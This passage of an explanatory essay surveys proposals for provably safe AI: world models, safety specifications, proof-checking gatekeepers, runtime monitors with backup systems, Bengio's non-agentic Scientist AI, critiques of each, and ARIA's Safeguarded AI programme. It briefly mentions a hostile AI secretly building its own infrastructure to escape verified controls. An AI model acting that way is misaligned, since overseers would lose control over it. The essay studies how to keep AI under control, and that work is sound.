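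Omohundro proposes to address Rowhammer by adding more physics to H. A model of the chip's materials and electromagnetic fields might let engineers identify every dangerous pattern of memory access and rewrite software to avoid it. The new proof would cover Rowhammer, but it would depend on the more detailed model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues try to make W an explicit part of the argument. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI itself can be an uninterpretable neural network, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

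One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. It might work like this:

1. The world model gives, for each DNA sequence x, an upper limit h(x) on the probability that somebody could use the product to cause serious harm.
2. The specification sets the highest acceptable probability, say one in a million.
3. An AI designs a sequence x and submits it with a proof that h(x) ≤ 10⁻⁶.
4. The machine checks the proof. If it is valid, the machine makes the DNA, and otherwise it refuses.

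As with proof-carrying code, the machine doesn't have to trust the AI. But the arrangement's safety depends on h, because if h gives too low a figure for a dangerous sequence, the machine will make that sequence with a valid proof attached.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, with no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. The levels in between include trained black-box simulators, models that human experts have audited, and models proved faithful to the laws of physics. They admit that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be out of reach. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. This makes the model easier to trust but the specification harder to meet. For example, if the model of a road lets any driver swerve at any moment,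 a self-driving car may have no safe option except to stay parked.

They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model in three ways. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps. An AI that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least

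(1 − ε)ⁿ

Small risks add up here as they do over a long series of rewrites. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for a thousand steps is only 37%. This is a sensible way to report a guarantee, but the proof can't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it.

Another answer is that good models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out dangerous plans reliably. But a verifier needs a model that covers every route to disaster, while such an AI needs to understand only one. The AI's model may also be hidden in billions of weights that nobody can audit.

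Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. I find no good reply to this in the critics' arguments, and making the beliefs explicit can be useful even if they are uncertain.

 The practical gain is that regulators and rivals can dispute the assumptions one at a time.

Bridge engineering shows how useful an imperfect model can be. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with good estimates and safety margins, without proving that a bridge would stand.

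Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the world model with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two differ. A backup is needed because some systems can't safely be switched off in the middle of a task, such as the controller of a self-driving car at speed. The monitor helps when the model's errors show up before they do damage.

### Is proof the only path?

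Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had made stronger claims a year earlier. They want proof requirements built into physical devices worldwide. Chips would run only code that carries a proof of compliance. Secure hardware would check a proof before a drone could fly or a laboratory machine could start, and further rules, such as a voting procedure, would govern changes to these requirements. If terrorists used an AI to design a virus, the design software, the chips, the DNA machine and the drones would not work for them.

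They expect the AI systems in this world to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A network would learn a task, and another AI would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code that a verifier can handle. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a toy case in which an automated tool turned a network that had learned addition into a Python program, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark also proposed making it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds.

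Tegmark and Omohundro start their argument that proof is the only path from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems. If a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it.

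If a finite machine with completely known rules can't be proved safe, then it is unsafe, because going through all its states would produce either a proof or a violation. But the record of those states might be too long to fit in the universe, so failing to find a proof is poor evidence of a flaw. In the physical world, the inference from unprovable to unsafe fails even if the search is complete, because the axioms are only somebody's partial description. For example, if the axioms about a bank vault don't mention the strength of steel, nobody can prove from them that a burglar won't tear the door off by hand, even though no burglar will.

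A system can also violate a property that has been proved of it, as Rowhammer shows, because a proof applies to a real system only if its description of that system is true. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible" depends on the same condition.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that neither proposal will produce strong guarantees against serious AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal bugs wouldn't make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect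 software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson thinks a trustworthy h for DNA is far beyond current biology. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Researchers at Google needed 1,400 terabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes at the same level of detail.

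One reader called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list, without simulating bodies. The reader is right that this is much easier to prove, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. A machine that made only sequences known to be harmless would block new threats, but it would also block a lot of useful research. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds sets a similar exercise, which is to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate biosecurity work. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that the biological models people were asking for would take something like a thousand years of progress.

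Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. The usual reply about software is that designers can choose a design they can verify, and he applied this to physical devices too.

Other readers doubted that knowing the fundamental laws would help much. One argued that a person who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not work out how it freezes under pressure. Another was confident that a computer of unlimited power could use the known laws to calculate the right freezing point. Both views can be true, but a verifier has to work with limited computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even someone with perfect knowledge of physics would need facts about human cells to tell whether a molecule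 is poisonous.

Another objection applies even when everything involved is software. Suppose we want to prove that a program that communicates with other computers will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. We would need the code of every server it might contact and a definition of harm that covers bugs nobody has found. Omohundro answered that his aim was to protect infrastructure against AI attacks. Under that plan, people would verify the server, not every program that might contact it. This is far more practical and resembles what the seL4 team achieved, but it would not prove that the AI is friendly. One reader pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge.

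Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. That would help after the device leaves the factory, but buyers would still need a reason to trust the factory.

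Some of Dickson's pessimism was about AI's ability to help. He accepted that it would make proofs easier, but expected little help with models and specifications before superintelligence, when it would be too late. Proofs have since become much easier. But as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) points out, they show only that a program meets its specification, so making them easier doesn't help establish that the specification matches the world.

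Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. To test the dispute, Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to be a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have both a verified design and at least three working copies. If somebody did, experts would have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. Goldhaber later put his own chances below 10%, because no relevant project had started. Even a lock was hard to specify. Readers asked whether an electronic key with adjustable teeth would count as a pick, and whether a robot arm that takes the real key out of its owner's pocket would count too.

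### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes restricting the kind of AI that is built. His "Scientist AI" would be non-agentic. It would form theories about the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. It could also judge whether another AI's proposed action is too risky, serving as the judge function in an output filter.

The mathematical core is Bayesian reasoning. Given data D, the system assigns each theory T a probability P(T | D), and estimates the chance of harm from an action as

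P(harm | D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | T, D)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose the data give a 99% probability to the theory that a new drug is harmless, and 1% to the theory that it kills half the people who take it. The estimated risk of death is 0.5%. A more cautious system could go by the worst theory with a probability of at least 1%, and would then put the risk at 50%. Unlike a system that commits itself to the likeliest theory, neither version would call the drug safe.

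Exact Bayesian reasoning is usually far too slow, so a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to approach the correct values as the network gets larger and trains for longer, but convergence in the limit doesn't show how far off a particular network is today. On their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, such convergence reaches level 6, while strong guarantees start at level 8, where there is also a bound on the error after a finite time. Even correct Bayesian probabilities could mislead if the system never considered the true theory.

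Builders can leave motors and internet access out of a system and prove that they have done so, but they would need separate evidence that a trained network has no goals, because that depends on its weights. Even without motors or internet access, the network's answers could affect the world through the people who read them.

### ARIA's programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the agency's founding beliefs for the area. One was that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on. Dalrymple conceded that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, but thought such an AI could help write specifications and then produce solutions that people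 can certify.

The resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

In November 2025 the agency dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already thought it likely that no applicant would be selected. The agency moved the £18 million to the programme's open-source tools for modelling and proof. As a demonstration, Dalrymple now favoured a formally verified firewall to protect connections between, for instance,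 parts of a power grid.

Nora Ammann then took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, she gives a second reason for the change of direction: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites an earlier American project in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter.

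This is close to the narrower aim that Omohundro defended, using AI to prove things about software and hardware without first proving the AI friendly. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. In May 2026 the funding for the tools was fully committed, but Ammann still described convincing demonstrations as a goal to reach before the programme ends in late 2027. The plan's open questions include how to show an outsider that a proof is about the system in use, which was one of Dickson's objections, and whether leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

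In August 2026 ARIA merged the whole research area, Mathematics for Safe AI, into another called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The only reason it gave was an "evolution" of its research portfolio. It said the original beliefs still held, the area's full remit would continue, and no active funding was affected.
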